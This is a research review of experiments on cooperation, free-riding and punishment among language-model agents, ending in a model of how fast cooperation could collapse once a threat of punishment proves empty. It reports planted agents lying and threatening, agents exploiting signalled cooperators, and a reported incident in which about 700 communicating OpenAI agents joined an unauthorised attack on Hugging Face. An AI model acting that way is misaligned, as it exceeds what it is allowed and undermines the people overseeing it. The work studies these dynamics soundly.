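With no risk, a contribution is lost and helps nobody, yet four of the five models still contributed. Three of those four largely stopped when the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. Much of the apparent cooperation here is therefore a default that one sentence in the prompt can turn off. Huynh and colleagues also warn against treating success among copies of one model as evidence that the model adapts to others.

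The last column shows how the models treated free-riders. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna paid less than half of what they paid among copies of themselves. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid its usual amount until the target was out of reach, then stopped. Qwen3-235B paid more than usual and kept paying after the target was out of reach.

Qwen3-235B also came closest to the human habit of free-riding at the end. Its agents typically contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds, but almost all contributed nothing in the tenth, so their groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents never missed the target, but when a Qwen3-235B agent replaced one of the six, they reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Five equal shares are not enough to reach the target, so a group could fail without any other agent copying the defector.

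### Decline, and what steadfast contributors change

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that contributions did fall in an experiment with three models from 2024 and 2025. Groups of ten agents played for ten rounds, carrying their earnings into the next round. The pot was tripled and split equally, so each token returned 0.3 tokens to the agent that contributed it. Agents typically began by contributing about 55 per cent of their wealth.

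In Hu and colleagues' regression, contributions fell by 3.1 percentage points a round in the baseline condition, which used DeepSeek-V3. At that rate they would halve in about nine rounds. Burton-Chellew and West found a similar average fall in published human games, 2.4 points a round. Hu and colleagues' regression also implies a steeper fall for GPT-4.1, about 4.5 points a round, and a slight rise for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

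In some groups, Hu and colleagues replaced one or two of the ten agents with programs that always contributed everything. One such program almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise. A simple calculation shows that this could happen even if the other agents were no more generous than before. Suppose each ordinary agent starts by giving 55 per cent of its wealth, then gives 90 per cent of the average it last saw from the other nine.

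| Steadfast contributors among ten | Measured change per round (percentage points) | Calculated contributions in round 10 | Calculated average change per round (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 | 21% | −3.7 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 51% | −0.5 |
| 2 | +1.2 | 66% | +1.2 |

The 90 per cent figure is invented, so the close match is partly luck. But the calculation shows why so few steadfast contributors can make such a difference. The ordinary agents give less than the average, but the steadfast ones keep raising it, so contributions settle above zero.

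Hu and colleagues' own analysis supports this. When the group included steadfast contributors, the other agents gave about 4 points less relative to what they expected from others, so they were, if anything, more willing to free-ride. The effect also disappeared once the steadfast contributors were gone. When each agent then played a single round with nine strangers, its contribution did not depend significantly on how many steadfast contributors it had met. GPT-4.1 was a partial exception, giving more if it had played with two steadfast contributors and everyone's contributions had been public.

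Adding steadfast cooperators can also backfire. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on Mao's study, in which people who refused to be the first to defect kept cooperation from unraveling. Groups of five copies of a small open model (7 to 12 billion parameters) played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs. In some groups, the researchers prompted two of the five copies to cooperate patiently, forgive defections and avoid defecting at the end.

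In groups of reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, the two prompted cooperators raised the other agents' cooperation by 9 percentage points and delayed their first defection by 0.6 rounds, across the three models tested. With two ordinary instruction-tuned models, they lowered cooperation by 10 points. The prompted cooperators themselves cooperated less in mixed groups than in groups where all five agents had the same prompt, by 4 to 24 points depending on the model.

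Cooperation in people's games tends to unravel from the last round backwards, but it did not always do so in these groups. Jung and colleagues describe agents that defected early or switched back and forth between cooperating and defecting. An agent may defect in round 2 and cooperate again in round 3, so the round of first defection is a poor measure of how fast cooperation is failing.

### Whom the agents punish

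In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) used language models from 2024 and early 2025 to repeat the experiment in which Gürerk and colleagues let people choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In the group with sanctions, each agent received 20 extra tokens that it could keep or spend on punishing or rewarding others. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the target, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1.

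| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of decisions to give 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in Gürerk's experiment | 18.3 | close to 0 by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
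| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The heavy free-riders were all reasoning models, and in groups of o1-mini, contributions eventually fell to zero. But the evidence against reasoning models in general is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run each of o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, and o3-mini at medium effort always gave more than 5 tokens.

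People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the opposite. Llama-3.3-70B matched human contributions while punishing far less often than it rewarded. The last column is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much any model punished in total.

Rewards can in principle also remove the gain from free-riding. When all seven agents are in one group, each contributed token returns about 0.23 to its owner, so an agent that gives nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15. That gain would disappear if the six others each paid about 2.6 tokens to every contributor and nothing to free-riders. But unlike punishers, they would have to keep paying even when everyone contributes. An empty promise of rewards also can't last long, because every contributor notices in the next round that the payments have stopped.

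Teo added a punishment stage to the standard game, with the usual rule that each token spent on punishment takes three from its target, and found no benefit at any model size. The last column below shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive number means the agents punished high contributors more than low ones.

| Model size (parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | With punishment | Change | Extra punishment per token contributed |
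|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions from 3.0 to 15.2 tokens, a gain of about 12.

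Three of the six models punished the most generous players, which makes contributing even less profitable. Only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. Revenge doesn't seem to explain the pattern, though it is a likely motive for much antisocial punishment among people. Agents that received more punishment in one round did not punish noticeably more in the next, and two of the three models already punished high contributors in the first round, before any agent had been punished.

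These results are fragile. When an agent's reply was unreadable, the program recorded it as no punishment. Renaming the sanction affected contributions more than adding it did. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions were 5.9 tokens when the prompt used the word "points" and 10.7 when it used "punishment", and no name worked best at every model size.

A more basic problem may be that the agents were not told they could be punished. None of the contribution prompts that Teo reprints mentions that punishment will follow. If the agents in the punishment condition received the same text, they had no threat to respond to, and at most saw their earnings fall afterwards. In Zurich, the announcement of punishment alone raised contributions. The gap between a gain of 12 tokens and a small loss may therefore partly reflect what each group was told.

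In two-player games, models differ sharply in whether they stop cooperating with a defector. In Jung and colleagues' tests against fixed strategies, Qwen3-8B cooperated 93 percentage points less often after a partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated. Llama-3.1-8B cooperated 28 points more often after being exploited, which gives its partner no reason to stop free-riding.

### Can cooperation recover?

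Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave a single agent the power to punish. Groups of five agents played 20 rounds. An agent got back 0.32 tokens for each token it contributed, and the researchers prompted every agent to maximise its own earnings. In some groups, one agent was the manager. It saw everyone's contribution and could spend up to 10 tokens of its own earnings each round on punishment and another 10 on rewards. Each token spent took 3 tokens from the agent being punished or gave 3 to the agent being rewarded.

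Grok 3 agents cooperated in 16 per cent of decisions when they played alone and in 100 per cent when they had a manager. Cooperation here means any contribution above zero, so an agent that gave 1 token in every round would score 100 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 100 per cent without a manager or communication while giving only half of its tokens.

The groups with a manager could also exchange messages, and the lone groups could not. Seyedin and colleagues ran other groups that could talk but had no manager, which makes it possible to separate the two changes:

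| Share of decisions above zero | No messages, no manager | Messages, no manager | Messages and a manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 16%, and 4.5% in a second experiment | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen Plus | 0% in both experiments | 62% | 56–76%, depending on how the manager got the job |

Talking accounts for nearly all of Grok 3's improvement. The manager added at most 5 points and had little clear effect on Qwen Plus. These were also separate groups, so no group lost its cooperation and then regained it. The result shows only that a model that free-rides in one setting will cooperate in another, whereas in Zurich the same people cooperated more after ten rounds of decline.

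The numbers are also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 96 per cent of decisions in one experiment and 55.5 per cent in another, apparently identical experiment. Seyedin and colleagues ran at most five games per condition and reported no margins of error.

In six further tests, a manager built on one model supervised four workers built on another. Qwen Plus workers contributed something in 91 to 95 per cent of decisions, and the results list no punishments or rewards. Each pairing played two games of 20 rounds, so these workers gave nothing in 8 to 14 of 160 decisions per pairing, apparently without being punished, and cooperation did not collapse. The managers' threat of punishment may have been empty, but it's impossible to tell whether the threat or the conversation kept the workers contributing.

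Seyedin and colleagues also tested groups of different models that had no manager but could exchange messages. One Qwen Plus agent among four Claude agents kept contributing, and the group scored 99.5 per cent. In groups that contained both Qwen Plus and Grok 3, those two models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20, and the groups scored between 80.5 and 90 per cent. The researchers conclude that a group can hold one defector in check but not two.

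One of their groups doesn't fit this pattern. When Qwen Plus played with one agent each from Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini, it was the only habitual free-rider, yet the group scored 85.5 per cent. Four copies of Claude may be better at getting a defector to cooperate than four different cooperators are, or the difference may be chance, since each mix played only two games.

It is also unclear whether free-riding spread to the others. The 85.5 per cent would result if the four cooperators contributed in every round and Qwen Plus in just over a quarter of them. Even the lowest score, 80.5 per cent, would result if three agents always contributed and the two defectors did so about half the time. The cooperators might still have given smaller amounts, which this measure would not show.

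Lessons from earlier games can hinder agents' recovery. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had four models from 2024 play a series of short games in which defection was profitable, then a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each game, another model summarised the lessons, and the researchers put the summary in the next prompt. Agents with these summaries averaged 153.6 tokens in the final game, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents given harmless general advice instead of the lessons averaged 251.1.

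Many agents with the original summaries justified defecting by citing the earlier failures. This looks like the reverse of the restart effect in people, who often begin a new game with renewed hope. But the measured difference is in earnings. Madmoun and Lahlou list the cooperation rate as zero with both kinds of advice, so the higher earnings may not come from more cooperation.

### Why the results differ

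**The model** affects contributions even when everything else is the same. In Hu and colleagues' game, one model's contributions rose while two others' fell, and in Seyedin and colleagues' silent groups, Qwen Plus gave nothing while Claude always gave half. These differences don't follow a simple order by model size or age. Some of the newest and some of the oldest models kept their contributions almost perfectly level.

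**The prompt** can change the answer completely, as the sentence about the agent's own payoff did for Claude Haiku 4.5. But models can respond differently to the same instruction. Seyedin and colleagues told all their agents to maximise their own earnings, and several still contributed in nearly every round.

**Communication** usually raises contributions. Across Seyedin and colleagues' six models, cooperation averaged 59 per cent without messages, 70 per cent with private messages only and 92 per cent with public messages, though Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated less with private messages than with none. Communication can also lower a group's earnings when its members can punish. In Madmoun and Lahlou's game with punishment, letting each agent send one word raised contributions from 48 to 71 per cent of tokens but cut earnings by nearly a third. They attribute the loss to agents exploiting and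 punishing those who had signalled that they would cooperate.

Studies also disagree about the effect of **the horizon**, meaning how long the agents expect the game to last. Teo's largest instruction-tuned model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had ten rounds. But announcing the final round in the prompt changed the model's behavior in only one of the settings tested. According to Teo, a 2026 benchmark by Affonso found that more capable models do defect in the last round. Cooperation may therefore unravel faster among models that are better at reasoning backwards from a known end, but it doesn't have to. Jung and colleagues made Qwen3-8B cooperate more, and defect later, by reminding it that the best move in one round may not give the highest total score.

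The studies also differ in **who can punish**. Teo let every agent punish, while Seyedin and colleagues gave that power to a single manager, who doesn't have to rely on others to join in. But Seyedin and colleagues' agents were also newer, could talk, and knew that a manager could punish them, so the better results can't be credited to the manager's position. The manager's power is also limited to taking away 30 tokens in total. An agent gains 13.6 tokens by contributing nothing, so punishment alone can deter two agents from doing this at once, but not three.

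## How fast could a population of AI agents unravel?

Nobody appears to have measured how fast a large population of AI agents stops cooperating once it learns that a threat of punishment is empty. The closest experiments measure how many agents it takes to overturn a convention, how much harm a planted defector does, and how far cooperation spreads from a few agents to others. Any estimate of the speed of a collapse also depends on assumptions about who sees a free-rider go unpunished and how firmly the agents believed the threat.

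### How many agents does it take to overturn a convention?

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, gave language-model agents a naming task like the one Centola used with people. At each meeting, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. An agent's prompt described only its last few meetings and did not mention that it belonged to a larger population. With three of the four models, groups of 24 agents agreed on a name by about round 15, where a round means as many meetings as there are agents. Groups of up to 200 took about as many rounds.

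The researchers then started groups in full agreement and added committed agents that always used a different name. The share needed to overturn the old name ranged from 2 per cent with Llama-3-70B (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent with Llama-2-70B (16 agents in a group of 24). Groups of Llama-3.1-70B agents abandoned one of the names without any committed agents. For most models, the committed agents had to succeed within 30 rounds, so a smaller share might have been enough in a longer experiment.

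Much of this range depends on which name the minority had to replace. As agents interacted, each model's groups came to favour one name over the other, even when single agents with no history chose both about equally often. A small minority could replace the less favoured name, but replacing the favoured one took far more agents.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured what share of committed agents it took to replace one word with another, for four open models whose agents remembered their last three meetings. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 per cent could replace one emotion word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, the shares were 21 and 29 per cent. Some words were replaced without any committed agents, and others were never replaced, however many there were.

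The critical share also changed with population size. As the population grew, the share rose for some pairs of words and fell for others, then settled at a stable value. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) likewise reports that simulations become predictable above a critical size. A threshold measured with 24 agents may therefore be wrong for 1,000. Once the share has settled, a threshold of 3 per cent means 30 agents in a population of 1,000 and 300 in 10,000, so a lone defector matters less in a larger population.

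Populations can tip even when the agents have no memory. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw the current opinions of all the others and stated its own. One formula fitted the results for almost all of nine models and 100 pairs of opinions:

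chance of choosing the first opinion = ½ × (1 + tanh[*β* × (*m* + *h*)])

Here *m* is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, *β* is the strength of the pull towards the majority, and *h* is the model's own leaning. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.

When agents are strongly pulled toward the majority opinion and have only a weak leaning of their own, the group can get stuck on an opinion it would not have reached from an even split. In one test with Google's Gemma 3 27B, adding 35 agents that never changed their opinion moved the other 50 to the opposite view, and the 50 kept that view after the 35 were removed. With another pair of opinions, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

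If the same formula governed contributions, it would produce a tipping point. With a pull of 2 and a leaning of 0.2 towards free-riding (both invented values), a population that started with nearly everyone contributing would settle at about 6 per cent free-riders. If the share of free-riders rose above about 28 per cent, it would keep growing until almost everybody was free-riding. With the same pull, a contributing majority could not last if the leaning towards free-riding exceeded about 0.27.

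As with the human experiments on conventions, these thresholds don't apply directly to cooperation maintained by punishment, because individuals gain from free-riding once punishment is gone. But the experiments show that language-model agents with fixed weights can change their collective behaviour within a few dozen rounds, and that the number of agents needed to cause such a change can vary enormously between models.

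### Planted defectors and cooperators

Other researchers have added uncooperative agents to groups that face a real conflict of interest. In *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025), Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues had four agents share a resource, such as a fishery, for up to 12 rounds. The agents talked and then decided how much to take. In some runs, one of the four followed a prepared plan to be greedy, lie, threaten the others or defect in some other way, and the program adjusted the plan after every round. The table shows how many rounds the resource lasted on average.

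| Model | Four ordinary agents | Three ordinary agents and one defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The paper's abstract contrasts rapid collapse with the "perfect system stability" of cooperative agents, but only the two GPT models were that stable in the runs without a defector. In those runs, Mistral-7B agents used up the resource in one round.

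A fishery can also collapse without cooperation collapsing, because one greedy agent can empty a lake while the other three keep to their limits. With GPT-5-mini, about 17 per cent of catches exceeded the sustainable amount. The defector made a quarter of all catches, so it could have made all the excessive ones. With GPT-4.1-mini the figure was 34 per cent, so other agents must have taken too much as well. They may have been copying the defector, or may have kept to their usual catch while the stock shrank.

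In a larger experiment, *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured cooperation directly. It had 104 agents play five-round prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with and without five agents instructed always to defect. Cooperation fell from 95 to 83 per cent with GPT-5.5 and from 78 to 65 per cent with GLM-4.7. Part of the drop came from the planted agents' own defection. Assuming they defected every time, the other 99 agents cooperated in about 87 per cent of decisions with GPT-5.5 and 69 per cent with GLM-4.7, a decline of 8 or 9 points. The gap lasted through all five rounds, but cooperation did not collapse in either population.

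Chen and colleagues also report a much more dramatic result for opinions. In a simulated financial crisis with one extremist planted among 104 agents, opinions shifted by 2.80 points on a seven-point scale, nearly as much as the 2.83 points with ten extremists. But they measured the shift from ratings the agents gave before any discussion. No group discussed the crisis without an extremist, so the discussion itself may have caused most of the shift.

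Cooperation can spread from planted agents too. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two teams of five agents play a ten-round game. Before each round, each team's members took turns arguing about whether to cooperate with the other team, then decided by majority vote. Teams of unmodified Qwen3-14B agents voted to cooperate in 25 per cent of rounds. Replacing one of the five with a "seed agent", a copy of the model trained on examples of persuasive arguments for cooperation, raised this to 62 per cent.

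Only part of that gain came from the cooperative training, since a copy trained on general reasoning problems also raised cooperation, to 41 per cent. The voting rule also magnified the seed's influence, because the seed needed only two allies to decide for the whole team. In a public goods game without a vote, one seed raised the other agents' contributions by about an eighth, and four seeds raised them by a quarter.

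The seeds worked mainly by persuading other agents. When Hsing and colleagues let a seed announce its vote but not argue for it, cooperation reached only 38 per cent. Seeds were also much less effective when they dealt with agents one at a time than when they addressed a whole team. In a trading simulation with 100 agents, half the population had to be cooperative seeds before ordinary agents traded well with one another late in the game. In the team game, one seed among 10 or 15 agents was enough for cooperation in at least 98 per cent of rounds.

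One agent trained by the same method to argue for defection cut cooperation in a team of Llama-3.1-8B agents from 62 to 13 per cent. The starting figure varied widely between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Teams that had included one cooperative seed still cooperated in 64 per cent of rounds after the researchers replaced it with an ordinary agent, down from 93 per cent. The agents could still see the result of the previous round, so a run of successful cooperation may have kept itself going for a while.

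In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents that had found a way to communicate with one another joined an unauthorised attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the AI evaluation organisation METR. The incident shows that many agents took part in a forbidden action, but it does not show that a deterrent failed.

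### From an empty threat to a collapse

Suppose all the agents in a population contribute because they expect free-riders to be punished, but the enforcers have stopped punishing. Cooperation collapses only after one agent free-rides and goes unpunished, the others learn of it, they lose confidence in the threat, and they start free-riding too. These stages move at different speeds and overlap, because some agents may be free-riding before others have heard about the first case.

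**Discovery** that free-riding goes unpunished can take the longest. If each agent free-rides by mistake with probability *ε* in any round, the first case among *N* agents takes an average of about 1/(*N* × *ε*) rounds to appear. The wait is therefore shorter in a larger population, and shorter still if agents deliberately test whether free-riding is punished.

How word spreads that free-riding goes unpunished depends on what agents can see. If each agent sees only its own results, the discovery stays with the agent that made it. In a group of four, the three other members may see it, and a public record can show it to everyone at once.

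**How fast an agent changes its belief** depends on how much earlier evidence it has. In the belief-updating example, one unpunished case was enough to change the belief of an agent 90 per cent sure of the threat, but an agent 99 per cent sure needed two. Ashery and colleagues saw something similar with names. Llama-3.1-70B agents whose first meeting ended in a mismatch switched names the next time in 97 per cent of cases, because that failure was their only evidence. Agents whose memory contained only successes with the stronger name resisted switching.

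An agent with frozen weights can change its action in the next round if its prompt contains the relevant information. An agent that learns through training has to wait for its next update, and may need to free-ride unpunished several times first unless it pools experience with other agents. Some agents may never act on the information, because many language models respond weakly or erratically to punishment.

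### Three illustrations for 1,000 agents

The following calculations use invented numbers to show how much the spread of news matters. They are not forecasts.

In a hypothetical population, 1,000 agents play the standard game in groups of four, reshuffled every round. At first, all of them contribute everything, though none would punish a free-rider. In any round, each agent has a 1-in-100,000 chance of developing a fault that makes it free-ride permanently, so the first fault appears after about 100 rounds on average. Any other agent that loses confidence in the threat of punishment contributes nothing from the next round on.

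**Frozen agents without shared information** see only their own results and do not react to one another. They free-ride only after developing a fault, which half the population will have done after about 69,000 rounds (ln 2 × 100,000). Cooperation declines but does not unravel, because no defection makes another more likely.

**Agents that learn from partners.** Each agent sees whether the three others in its group free-ride and whether anyone punishes them. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of the threat keeps contributing only if it has contributed so far and none of its three partners free-rides. The share of contributors, *c*, therefore becomes *c* × *c*³ = *c*⁴ after each round:

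99.9% → 99.6% → 98.4% → 93.8% → 77.4% → 35.9%

As in the earlier example with reshuffled groups, more than half the population has stopped after five rounds. If the agents are 99 per cent sure and so need to see two cases, reaching that point takes about 28 rounds. In both calculations, I ignore new faults, which would rarely occur in so short a time.

If all the agents read one shared record, every agent sees every unpunished case before the next round. If they start out 90 per cent sure that free-riding is punished, the whole population stops contributing one round after the first fault. If they start out 99 per cent sure, everyone stops after two rounds, because the faulty agent has to free-ride twice.

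The table converts these rounds to clock time for agents that make one decision a minute or one a day.

| | Rounds | One decision a minute | One decision a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the first fault | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 100 days |
| Half-life after that: | | | |
| Frozen agents, no shared information | about 69,000 | 48 days | 190 years |
| Learning from partners, 90% sure | 5 | 5 minutes | 5 days |
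| Learning from partners, 99% sure | 28 | 28 minutes | 4 weeks |
| One shared record, 90% sure | 1 | 1 minute | 1 day |
| One shared record, 99% sure | 2 | 2 minutes | 2 days |

When news spreads among the agents, the population takes far longer to reach its first fault than to collapse after it. Someone watching only the contributions would see about 100 calm rounds, then a collapse with very little warning. If the agents make one decision a day, a supervisor might notice the first free-riders and restore punishment in time, but if they make one a minute, half of them could stop contributing before anyone looks at the log.

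Freezing the parameters does not protect the agents in the second and third illustrations, because they still get the news through their prompts, as De Marzo and colleagues' agents did.

How long agents remember can matter too. An agent that needs to see two unpunished cases must still remember the first when it sees the second. If agents remember only their last three rounds, the 28 rounds become roughly 50.

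### What could speed a collapse, and what could slow it

**Shared models** could remove much of the delay. In the illustrations, faults strike one agent at a time, but agents that run on the same model may all misread the same instruction or react to the same software update. If a fault hit 100 of the 1,000 agents at once, those that learn from partners and are 90 per cent sure would pass the halfway point in two rounds instead of five. Copies of one model are also likely to have similar beliefs and thresholds, so fewer agents would keep cooperating after the others stop.

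Different models may respond very differently to the same pressure. In Chen and colleagues' election simulation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents moved 0.9 points towards the extremists' position on the seven-point scale, while agents built on three other models moved about 2.8. A mixed population might therefore collapse more slowly, but it could also contain a few easily swayed models that start the collapse.

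**Shared memory** has the largest effect in the calculations because it removes the time news takes to travel. It weakens a deterrent that is not enforced, but it can also make a working one more credible. If enforcement catches four free-riders in five, the shared record will usually show punishment, and a single escape will soon look like an exception.

Rapid decisions leave people less time to respond, though they don't change the number of rounds it takes for cooperation to unravel. The danger is greatest when agents act much faster than the enforcement system can review cases. If agents act every minute and a review takes a day, thousands of unpunished decisions could accumulate before the first penalty, and agents might wrongly conclude that no penalty is coming.

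**Insensitivity to incentives** slows the unraveling. An agent that contributes by default, whatever it expects to earn, has no reason to stop when punishment disappears. Many language models seem to behave this way, though one sentence in the prompt can override this default.

Trained cooperation may be sturdier, but it offers limited protection if it covers only part of the population. If 40 per cent of agents never free-ride, about the share of steadfast players in Mao's experiment, agents that learn from partners and are 90 per cent sure of the threat would take seven rounds to pass the halfway point instead of five. If more than half never free-ride, contributions never halve. Training may also fail under persuasion. The Llama agents in Hsing and colleagues' experiment cooperated in most rounds on their own until one teammate argued for defection.

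**Separate enforcers** can stop a collapse from reaching everyone. The 1,000 agents could be divided into ten sections of 100, each with its own enforcer, with agents playing only within their section. If agents regard the enforcers as unrelated, an empty threat in one section reduces the population's contributions by at most a tenth. This protection fails if agents suspect that the enforcers are alike, and they would have good reason to if the enforcers ran on the same model with the same instructions.

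On present evidence, cooperation among language-model agents could collapse within a few rounds, but this seems far from the default. Such a rapid collapse requires agents that respond to incentives, can see one another free-ride unpunished, and are not already very confident that free-riding will be punished. Many of the agents in experiments do not respond to incentives. Developers would remove two of the main obstacles to collapse if they made agents better at pursuing rewards and connected them through shared records.
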